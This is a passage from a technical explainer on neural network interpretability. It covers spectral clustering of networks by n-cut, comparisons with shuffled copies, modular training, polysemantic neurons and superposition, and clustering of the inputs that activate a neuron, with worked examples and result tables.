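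A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a weight that gives its strength. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a trained network into a graph using only its learned weights. In a fully connected network, each neuron, input pixel and output score becomes a node. An edge joins each pair of nodes in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. Nodes in the same layer have no edges between them because the network doesn't connect them directly.

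In a convolutional network, each channel becomes a node. In a layer with 3-by-3 filters, nine weights connect each input channel to each output channel, and the strength of the edge between them is the sum of the nine absolute values. Where batch normalisation rescales a channel's output, Filan and colleagues rescale its edges to match. They leave the input image and any fully connected layers at the end out of the graph.

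Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. The invented neuron from the first section has a weight of −1.5 to the score for 2 and +0.5 to the scores for 4 and 9, so its strongest edge leads to 2, the digit whose score it lowers. A group in such a graph contains neurons that strongly affect each other, whether they raise or lower each other's outputs.

### Scoring a division with the n-cut

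The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ follows the strong connections:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges leaving group $X_i$. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the weights of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. Some definitions halve the whole sum.

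Suppose neurons a and c are in one layer and b and d in the next. The edges a–b and c–d have weight 3, and a–d and c–b have weight 1. Each neuron has a total edge weight of 4, so any group of two has a volume of 8.

| Groups | Weight leaving each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5 |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2 |

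The groups in the last row are the two layers. They get the worst possible score because no edge stays inside a layer, so a good group has to span more than one layer. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of it, here 25%, 75% and 100%.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for it. Spectral clustering finds a good division instead.

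1. Write the edge weights as a table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be a table with each neuron's total edge weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}A$, where $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that multiplication by $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalue is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
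4. Describe each neuron by its $k$ numbers, one from each list, and sort the neurons into $k$ groups with k-means.

The four-neuron graph has these eigenvectors, with the numbers in the order a, b, c, d.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.5 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 |

For two groups, the method keeps the top two rows. The numbers in the top row are all the same, so k-means groups by the 1s and −1s in the second row, putting a with b and c with d. The eigenvalue 0.5 exactly equals the n-cut of that grouping because the two groups have equal volumes and the second row contains only 1s and −1s. In a real network the numbers fall in between, so k-means has to round them to form definite groups and may miss a better division.

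### Trained networks against shuffled copies

A low n-cut doesn't prove that training has organised a network into parts, because a graph with a few strong edges and many weak ones is often easy to cut, wherever the strong ones are. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. (For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edges between channels.) Each copy has the same weights as the original, so if the original has a lower n-cut, the arrangement of the weights must be responsible. If the arrangement were random, the original would have a lower n-cut than all 50 copies about 2% of the time.

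They trained five networks for each setting and divided every network into 12 clusters. The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were about 98% accurate on MNIST. The small convolutional networks had three layers of 64 channels and were about 99% accurate. For CIFAR-10 they used a 13-layer VGG network, which had a test accuracy of 87% to 91%. They also measured each network after pruning, which here meant training it further while setting its smallest weights to zero until 90% of all its weights were zero. This table shows some of their results. An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights, and an L2 penalty grows with their squares.

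| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
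| Convolutional, MNIST | L2 penalty | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | L2 penalty, pruned | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and L2 penalty, pruned | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

Fully connected MNIST networks trained without an L1 or L2 penalty are consistently but only slightly more clustered than their shuffled copies. In the plain networks, an average of 83.5% of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it, compared with 84.7% in the shuffled copies. Dropout and pruning widen the gap to 70% against 77%. Even then, most of a cluster's connection weight leads to other clusters, so these networks don't consist of separate parts that one could study in isolation.

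The convolutional results are much less consistent. On MNIST, only the networks with an L2 penalty and no pruning beat their shuffled copies, and pruning reversed that result. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed both dropout and pruning to beat their copies, and people rarely prune such networks. Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

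Some shuffled copies have surprisingly low n-cuts, such as 2.72 for the pruned networks with an L1 penalty. This is probably because such training leaves a few heavy weights concentrated on a few neurons, and shuffling scatters them. When a heavy edge joins two neurons that have few other connections, separating the pair from the rest of the network adds almost nothing to the n-cut. If so, a trained network that has a higher n-cut than its shuffled copies may still have meaningful parts. Filan and colleagues had a similar problem with the trained networks themselves. With an L2 penalty, small groups of neurons sometimes became almost disconnected from the rest, and the n-cut fell close to zero. They retrained those networks until this no longer happened.

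The number of clusters mattered little as long as it was not too small. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, pruned fully connected networks usually beat their copies. With two clusters, none of the 40 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST beat its copies.

### The weak CIFAR-10 results of 2020

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the group's 2021 work replaced, tested fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. It used 4 clusters and 320 shuffled copies, and reduced the images to 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. All the networks were pruned versions of the same four-layer design.

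| Data | Dropout | Test accuracy | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 98% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 42% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 42% | 9 of 10 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all their copies, while nine of those trained with dropout were more clusterable than all of theirs. The networks trained with dropout were no more accurate, so dropout's effect on the weights seems to matter more than accuracy, even though a network that misclassifies most pictures may not have learned any organised parts.

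The effect of dropout is unexpected. Dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few inputs, which should spread its connections more widely and make the network harder to cut. The near-copies of neurons that Lange and colleagues found in MNIST networks trained with dropout may explain the effect, because duplicates with similar connections might make the network easier to cut.

### What makes a network clusterable

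Filan and colleagues also asked whether clusters appear automatically during training or only when the network learns something. They trained fully connected networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels, staying at 10% accuracy, and after pruning were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. They then cut the set to 3,000 noise images so that networks could memorise it. All ten networks trained without dropout did so, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, with an average n-cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15 for the copies.

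Learning therefore seems to produce the clusters, even when what the network learns has no meaningful structure. The gap for memorised noise is about as large as the gap for MNIST under the same kind of training (8.88 against 9.18), although random noise with random labels has no loops, strokes or other parts for a cluster to handle. A cluster in a digit classifier may therefore not correspond to anything meaningful either.

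Other experiments used tasks with a known structure, and networks formed clearer clusters when the task split naturally into parts. In one task, each image contained two narrow MNIST digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. One set of neurons could read the left digit and another the right, and the network could then combine the results. In the comparison task, both digits belonged to the same class, and the network only had to name it. After pruning, networks that added digits had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their copies. Networks that named the shared digit had an average of 8.92, compared with 9.04 for their copies.

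A different mixture did not have this effect. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with images of vertical lines, labelled by the number of lines. If networks used separate clusters for separate kinds of image, those trained on the mixture should have had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either set alone. Instead, their n-cuts averaged 7.96, between the averages for networks trained only on lines (7.36) and only on digits (8.88).

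### Are the clusters important and coherent?

The n-cut depends only on the network's weights. Filan's doctoral thesis on this work, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), acknowledges that measuring the n-cut does not establish functional relevance. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tried to establish it by deleting whole groups of neurons and comparing the damage with that from deleting random groups.

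1. Build a graph from the weights, as before, or from activations. In the activation graph, the edge between two neurons is the square of the Spearman correlation between their activations, so neurons with opposite responses also get a strong edge.
2. Divide the network into 16 clusters by spectral clustering, then split each cluster by layer.
3. For each resulting group, draw 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
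4. Measure the group and its 19 rivals, and record how it ranks among the 20.

A group counts as important if deleting it lowers accuracy more than deleting the random groups. It counts as coherent if its neurons seem to respond to something in common. The main measure of coherence uses activation maximisation to search for one picture that produces the largest total activation across the group, with negative activations counted by their absolute value. If a single picture can strongly activate the whole group, the neurons probably detect related features. Hod and colleagues also checked whether the group was tied to particular classes by measuring how unevenly deleting it lowered accuracy across classes and how confidently the network classified the group's picture.

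They summarised the ranks with the Fisher statistic:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the position of group $i$ in its ranking, from 0.025 for the top of the 20 to 0.975 for the bottom. The value of $F$ would average 0.98 for random groups and would be 3.69 if every group ranked first. Because of the logarithm, a few top ranks raise $F$ much more than low ranks reduce it. If half the groups ranked first and half ranked last, $F$ would be 1.86, although a typical group would be no more important than a random one.

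A second number, the effect measure, describes the typical group. It is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the group's score and $\mu$ is the average score of the random groups it is compared with, so 1 means no difference. The measure tends to come out low. If half the groups did no damage and the other half did twice as much as the random groups, it would be 0.67, even though the average damage would be the same as for the random groups.

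The table shows averages over five networks, each clustered as a whole.

| Network and data | Graph built from | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Pictures: Fisher | Pictures: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
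| Convolutional, MNIST | activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |

Every Fisher statistic for importance is significantly above chance, but only one of the effect measures is clearly above 1. In each kind of network, deleting some of the clusters does unusually large damage, but deleting a typical cluster does about as much damage as deleting a random group of neurons, or less. The exception is the fully connected MNIST network clustered by weights, where deleting a typical cluster does roughly a quarter more damage than deleting a random group.

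Clusters in the convolutional MNIST networks were no more coherent than expected by chance. Those in the fully connected MNIST networks ranked slightly high on coherence, but the pictures excited them hardly more than they did random groups. In the CIFAR-10 networks, one picture excited a typical activation-based cluster about twice as strongly as a random group. This result is almost guaranteed by how the clusters were formed, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together should respond to the same picture.

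Hod and colleagues conclude that all their ways of clustering gave similar results. This is fair for importance, since neither kind of graph consistently does better, but less convincing for the pictures on CIFAR-10. When they clustered each layer separately, the groups found from weights had a Fisher statistic of 1.00 on this test, which is chance level, while those found from activations had 2.67. Still, the success of weight-based clusters is the more interesting result, because finding them requires no images.

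Clusters rarely corresponded to classes. In the MNIST networks, the Fisher statistics for uneven damage lay between 0.70 and 1.03, so the damage from deleting a cluster was no more specific to certain digits than the damage from deleting random neurons. In the CIFAR-10 networks, some weight-based clusters had very uneven effects across classes (2.12), but the typical cluster's effects were much less specific than those of a random group (0.41). This fits the earlier evidence that class names describe hidden neurons poorly.

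The networks that added two digits are a good test of clustering because we know which parts to expect. For each first-layer cluster, Hod and colleagues made a picture of the pixels its neurons tracked. Almost every cluster mainly tracked one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups of neurons. So clustering can find meaningful parts of a network when the task itself has obvious parts.

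Clustering may merely collect duplicate neurons. A group of near-copies would be coherent, and deleting it could do great damage, but it would not be a part of the network with its own task. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Clustering by activations should favour duplicates, yet those clusters were not reliably more important. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates, and the clusters in these networks remained important under most settings. However, the paper lists the same numbers for the picture tests as for the deletion tests on these networks, presumably through a copying mistake, so the second reason holds only for importance.

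Hod and colleagues recommend their tests for screening, because the tests pick out groups of neurons worth investigating but don't identify what a group does. Someone would still have to study the group's pictures, its connections and how much deleting it harms recognition of each digit.

### Penalties and starting weights

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, researchers can try to force stronger ones. Filan and colleagues tried this by adding the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian to the training loss. A low second eigenvalue means that the graph is easy to divide in two, and low third and fourth eigenvalues mean that it is easy to divide further.

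Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the network's outputs. Training could therefore lower the penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the network any more modular. To prevent this, they reset the size of each neuron's incoming weights after every training step and adjusted the outgoing weights to match. They tested the method on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and ten networks per setting.

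| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Without pruning, the networks lost no accuracy, but they were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The combination that did make them more clusterable raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%.

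Their less computationally demanding method changes only the starting weights. They assigned each hidden neuron at random to one of ten groups, multiplied the weights between groups by 0.6 and those within a group by 4.6, and then trained as usual. On full-sized MNIST digits, pruned networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their copies, and lost no accuracy. Because the groups were random, this shows only that training can preserve an imposed division and that a fully connected network can classify digits about as well with it. With milder factors, the method had little effect on convolutional networks. No pruned convolutional network on MNIST had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and neither did any VGG network on CIFAR-10.

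### Training with separate blocks

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that training CIFAR-10 networks with a loss that discourages connections between clusters produced clusters containing different, smaller circuits for the ten classes. A circuit here is the part of a network that produces a particular answer. Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some of its interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well.

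The replacement is Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, which measures clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Squaring makes large weights count for more. In the four-neuron example, the grouping {a, b} and {c, d} keeps 75% of the absolute weight inside its groups, but $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9. If all the weights are equal, $C$ is $1/k$ for $k$ equal clusters.

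Golechha and colleagues first looked for clusters in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a version of spectral clustering, using either the weights or the way the weights changed during training. The best division into two clusters had a $C$ of only about 0.6, against 0.5 for a random one. They then trained networks to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \lambda C$$

with $\lambda = 40$. They fixed the clusters in advance as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. The order of neurons in a fresh network is arbitrary, so nothing is lost by choosing blocks before training.

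Golechha and colleagues tested what each of four blocks did in a CIFAR-10 network by measuring accuracy on every class with only that block switched on, and again with only that block switched off. A block is sufficient for a class if accuracy on that class stays high with only that block on, and necessary if accuracy drops when it is off. One block seemed both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. A third did well on ships and also helped with airplanes and birds, and the researchers speculate that it responds to pointed fronts.

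The test for sufficiency has a serious weakness, because a network reduced to one block may give the same answer to almost every image. If it always answers "deer", it gets 100% on deer and 0% on the other nine classes. It then looks like a specialised deer detector, although these scores require no ability to recognise deer. Counting how often the reduced network answers "deer" for other animals would show whether it can tell them apart. Apparent specialisation also needs to be compared with results from an ordinary network cut into four equally arbitrary blocks.

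In a revised abstract, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues drop the claim of specialisation. They report that their clustered networks are no more specialised by task than ordinary ones, although they do form smaller circuits. They measured a circuit's size by removing connections that did not contribute to a given class and counting the share of parameters that remained. Smaller circuits leave researchers fewer connections to search when they trace how the network recognises, for example, a ship. Part of the reduction follows directly from the penalty. With four equal blocks, only a quarter of a layer's weights lie inside blocks, so if training pushes the rest to nearly zero, any circuit in that layer will shrink even if the computation is no simpler.

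It is hard to judge how much the penalty reduces accuracy. The clustered CIFAR-10 network classified more than 95% of each class correctly, which suggests a modest reduction, but measuring it requires a comparison with an identical network trained without the penalty.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work that creates modules during training. It reports that modules specialise when they compete, whether training is sparse or dense. Sparse training also forces each module to work on its own, while dense training produces specialists that depend on one another. This matters for explanation because nobody can understand a module in isolation if it works only alongside the others.

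Other methods train networks to form modules of a chosen kind. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) adds three terms to the loss, which push images of the same class to activate similar patterns of neurons, images of different classes to activate different patterns, and weak activations towards zero. Finding a group of neurons for each class in such a network would not show that ordinary training produces these groups, since the added terms create them. The method also resembles Leavitt and Morcos's reward for class-selective channels, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

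In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) encouraged modules to form without specifying what they should do. They gave each neuron a position on a plane, penalized long connections more than short ones, and periodically swapped neurons to shorten the strongest connections. Their networks, which steered an agent around small grid worlds, split into one module for each axis of movement. Changing a module's weights confirmed its role. Stronger penalties separated the modules more cleanly but moderately reduced the agent's success. Moving left or right is a separate problem from moving up or down, much as reading the left digit is separate from reading the right one. Classifying a single digit has no such obvious division, which may be why its modules are hard to find or name.

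### Modules hidden in mixtures of neurons

Every method so far assigns each neuron to a single group, so all of them can miss a network's separate parts when those parts share neurons. Suppose one signal, $s$, helps a network tell 4s from 9s, and another, $t$, helps it tell 3s from 8s. If one neuron outputs $s+t$ and another $s-t$, deleting either neuron makes the network worse at both tasks, and no grouping of the neurons separates the two signals. The next layer can still easily use each signal on its own, because half the sum of the two outputs is $s$ and half the difference is $t$.

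Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden parts. They trained a transformation of a layer's activations so that one set of coordinates was enough for one task and another set was enough for a second task. They then zeroed one set, transformed the activations back, and measured the damage to each task. The two parts count as separate if removing one harms only the first task and removing the other harms only the second.

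They tried this on recurrent networks trained on a series of simple decision tasks. In networks with tanh neurons, groups of neurons showed no separation between two unrelated tasks, with a score of 0.00. Allowing rotations of the activations raised the score to 0.37, and allowing more general mixtures raised it to 0.47. In networks with a smooth version of ReLU, groups of neurons scored 0.59 without any rotation or mixing. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore affect whether the parts of a network correspond to groups of neurons.

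Saha and colleagues did not test their method on MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifiers. The convolutional MNIST networks whose n-cuts were no better than those of their shuffled copies would be good candidates, since they may have no separate parts or may have parts spread over the same channels. However, the method needs two tasks to separate. These could be telling 4s from 9s and telling 3s from 8s, but nobody knows whether a digit classifier handles them separately.

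## Grouping the images that activate one neuron

Sorting neurons into groups works best when each neuron does one thing, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things would belong to several groups. For such a neuron, researchers can instead sort the images that activate it into groups and describe each group separately.

### Why one label fails

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three such neurons, which Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 near the output of a ResNet50 image classifier. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and the third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

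Single-word labels describe neurons like these poorly. Suppose the ten images that activate a neuron most are five clock faces and five tall birds. If "clock" has a probability of 0.6 on every clock and 0.01 on every bird, the product that CLIP-Dissect computes for it is about $8\times10^{-12}$. A vague word such as "pattern", with a probability of 0.1 on all ten images, gets a higher product of $10^{-10}$. The method's correction for words that suit the whole layer may lower the score of "pattern", but then the label is "clock" or "bird", and either one misses half of the images. On the five clocks alone, the product is about 0.08 for "clock" and 0.00001 for "pattern".

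*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature. It uses "polysemantic" only for neurons whose features are unrelated. For example, a neuron that responds to 7s with and without a crossbar is multifaceted, while one that responds to the crossbar of a 7 and the loop of a 6 is polysemantic. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so whether to call a neuron that responds to both multifaceted or polysemantic is a matter of judgement.

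### Superposition, or an accident

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons in a CIFAR-10 network, A and B, have to store three features: antlers, wheels and beaks. Give each feature a direction, which is a pair of numbers: (0.87, 0.5) for antlers, (−0.87, 0.5) for wheels and (0, −1) for beaks. Drawn on a plane, these are the corners of a triangle. When a feature is present, A and B output its pair of numbers, and when several are present their pairs add up. The next layer can then estimate how strongly feature $i$ is present with

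$$\hat x_i = \text{ReLU}(f_i\cdot h)$$

where $h$ holds the outputs of A and B, and $f_i$ is the feature's direction.

| The picture shows | A | B | Estimate for antlers | Estimate for wheels | Estimate for beaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antlers | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wheels | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| beaks | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| antlers and wheels | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

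The estimates are exact when a picture contains only one feature. For antlers, the raw results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A picture of a deer beside a truck gives half the right strength for both antlers and wheels, and a picture with all three features gives the same estimates as a picture with none. B responds equally to antlers and wheels, so its top images would be a mixture of deer and trucks.

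This way of storing features is useful only if they rarely appear together. If each of the three is independently present in 5% of images, about 5% of the images with at least one of them have more than one. If each is present in half of the images, the share is 57%.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and recover them with a ReLU. When features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger layers can store many more features because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number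 of neurons. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, since their data were synthetic.

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. In the earlier example of two neurons that output $s+t$ and $s-t$, each neuron responds to both signals, but the layer stores no more signals than it has neurons.

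*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) gives a rival account in which the mixing is an accident of the starting weights. Before training, each feature happens to activate one neuron slightly more than the others, and training strengthens that link. Two unrelated features can start with the same neuron and keep sharing it, even if the layer has spare neurons. If each of 100 features starts with a randomly chosen neuron, about 50 pairs of features will share one on average in a layer of 100 neurons, and about five pairs will in a layer of 1,000. Sharing also does little harm when two features never appear in the same image, and no MNIST image contains both the crossbar of a 7 and the loop of a 6.

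A neuron's responses cannot show which account is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that establishing superposition would require recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons, and that neuron labels don't show how many features there are or how they are arranged. There is no agreed count of the features in a digit classifier. A method that sorts a neuron's images works the same way whichever account is right.

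### What the clustering replaces

The general procedure is to collect the images that activate a neuron, represent each one as a list of numbers, cluster the lists, and describe each cluster.

Clustering the images that activate one neuron splits that neuron's label into one for each cluster, but the neuron is still the thing being explained. Clustering neurons, by their activity or their connections, explains the group rather than the individual neuron. In both cases, a person, a search through logical formulas, CLIP or a language model still has to name what the members of each cluster share. Any weakness in the naming method therefore remains, although naming is easier if each cluster contains only one kind of thing.

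The numbers used to describe each image largely determine what the clusters can reveal. Clustering the invented neuron's images by activation would put the 4s and 9s together, while clustering them by content could separate them. A method that collects only the images that activate the neuron most strongly would miss the 7s, the digits the network needs this neuron for.

### Splitting a neuron's range of activations

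*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) fitted its logical formulas to the strongest 0.5% of a channel's outputs, as Network Dissection does with single concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the method to all outputs above zero.

1. Collect every non-zero output of the channel, at every position in every image.
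2. Sort these numbers into five groups with k-means. Each item is a single number, so each group is an unbroken range, from very weak outputs to very strong ones.
3. For each range, mark the pixels where the channel's output falls inside it.
4. Find the formula of three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose labelled regions have the highest IoU with the marked pixels.

Mu and Andreas's search took about an hour for one range of one channel, so searching five ranges would have been impractical. La Rosa and colleagues use the sizes and outer limits of the labelled regions to compute an upper bound on each formula's score. They skip formulas whose bound is too low, which can't lose the best candidate. In a test on 100 channels, the average number of formulas that needed a full calculation fell from 39,656 to 129, and the time fell to under two minutes.

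The main experiments used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions, and the last layer of ResNet18. In this table, a default label is one that the method also gives to untrained networks.

| Range of outputs | Average IoU | Share of channels with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

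The average IoU over the five ranges is 0.15, against 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method and 0.05 for Network Dissection. But the improvement comes almost entirely from the weak ranges, whose labels are the least informative. For the strongest outputs, splitting the range made little difference (0.09 against 0.08). Typical default labels are mixtures of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", which score well because they cover so much of every picture. Even if a range covered a random half of all pixels and a label covered an unrelated half, their IoU would be a third.

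The comparison with untrained networks is the most useful part of the study because it shows which labels to ignore. La Rosa and colleagues found a similar pattern in DenseNet161, whose outputs they recorded without a ReLU. Its default labels clustered in the middle range, where outputs are closest to zero. So in both networks, outputs near zero seem to correspond to no specific concept.

The middle and upper ranges do add information about what a channel responds to. One channel responded to streets, in more and more specific settings as its output rose. Another had labels about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels by hand and judged about 85% polysemantic over the full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest outputs. The two figures are hard to compare. La Rosa and colleagues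 gave each channel five formulas of three concepts, so they had to relate fifteen concepts instead of three, and the default labels are unrelated to almost any object. They also describe the judgement as subjective.

Research on language models also gives reason to doubt labels that cover a whole neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that were most active on each of two classes of film review, and found that the two selections shared more than 60% of their neurons. Two random selections of that size would share 30%. However, neurons that output large numbers on any text would appear in both selections, so the overlap overstates how many neurons have two distinct meanings.

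### Multiplying the input by the neuron's weights

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clusters a neuron's inputs by the parts that the neuron responds to. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the neuron receives on some input, and $w$ its list of weights. The neuron embedding is

$$e = h\odot w$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Adding up the entries of $e$, plus the bias, and applying $\sigma$ would give the neuron's output, so the embedding is simply the neuron's calculation stopped one step early. It records how much each incoming number contributed.

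Suppose a second-layer MNIST neuron receives the outputs of three detectors, for open angles, closed loops and slanted strokes, with weights 2, 2 and 0.

| Image | $h$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| slanted 4 | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) |
| slanted 9 | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 6, 0) |
| upright 4 | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |

The neuron responds equally to all three images: an upright 4, a slanted 4 and a slanted 9. Foote measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. With the raw inputs $h$, the slanted 4 is closer to the slanted 9 (0.26) than to the upright 4 (0.49), so clustering would group the images by slant, which doesn't affect the neuron's response. With the embeddings, the two 4s are at distance 0 from each other and 1 from the 9.

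If the neuron instead had all its weight on a single detector for the upright stroke that 4s and 9s share, the three embeddings would point in the same direction and form one cluster. Embeddings can therefore distinguish a neuron that responds to one shared feature from a polysemantic one, which the top images alone can't do. But if the detectors in the previous layer are themselves polysemantic, unrelated features can produce the same embedding. And in the first hidden layer the inputs are pixels, so a 4 written a few pixels further left could end up in a different cluster from an otherwise identical 4.

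Foote tested the clustering on GPT2-small, a language model, with texts in place of images. For each neuron he collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation, then merged the closest examples and clusters until the remaining clusters were more than 0.5 apart. With embeddings, the average distance between examples in the same cluster was 0.21 and the distance between clusters was 0.73. With raw inputs, these distances were 0.31 and 0.63. Tighter clusters are not necessarily more meaningful, but the individual cases are persuasive. One neuron had six distinct behaviours. Another had a main behaviour that outnumbered a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so someone who looked at nine random examples would miss the rare one about 84% of the time.

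### A penalty for mixed meanings on MNIST

Foote also used the embeddings to train units that each respond to one thing. He started from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from them. If superposition packs several features into each neuron, the extra units give each feature a place of its own. The training loss was

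$$\text{loss} = \text{MSE} + \lambda_1\sum_j |a_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j \big(1-\cos(\bar h_j\odot w_j,\; h\odot w_j)\big)$$

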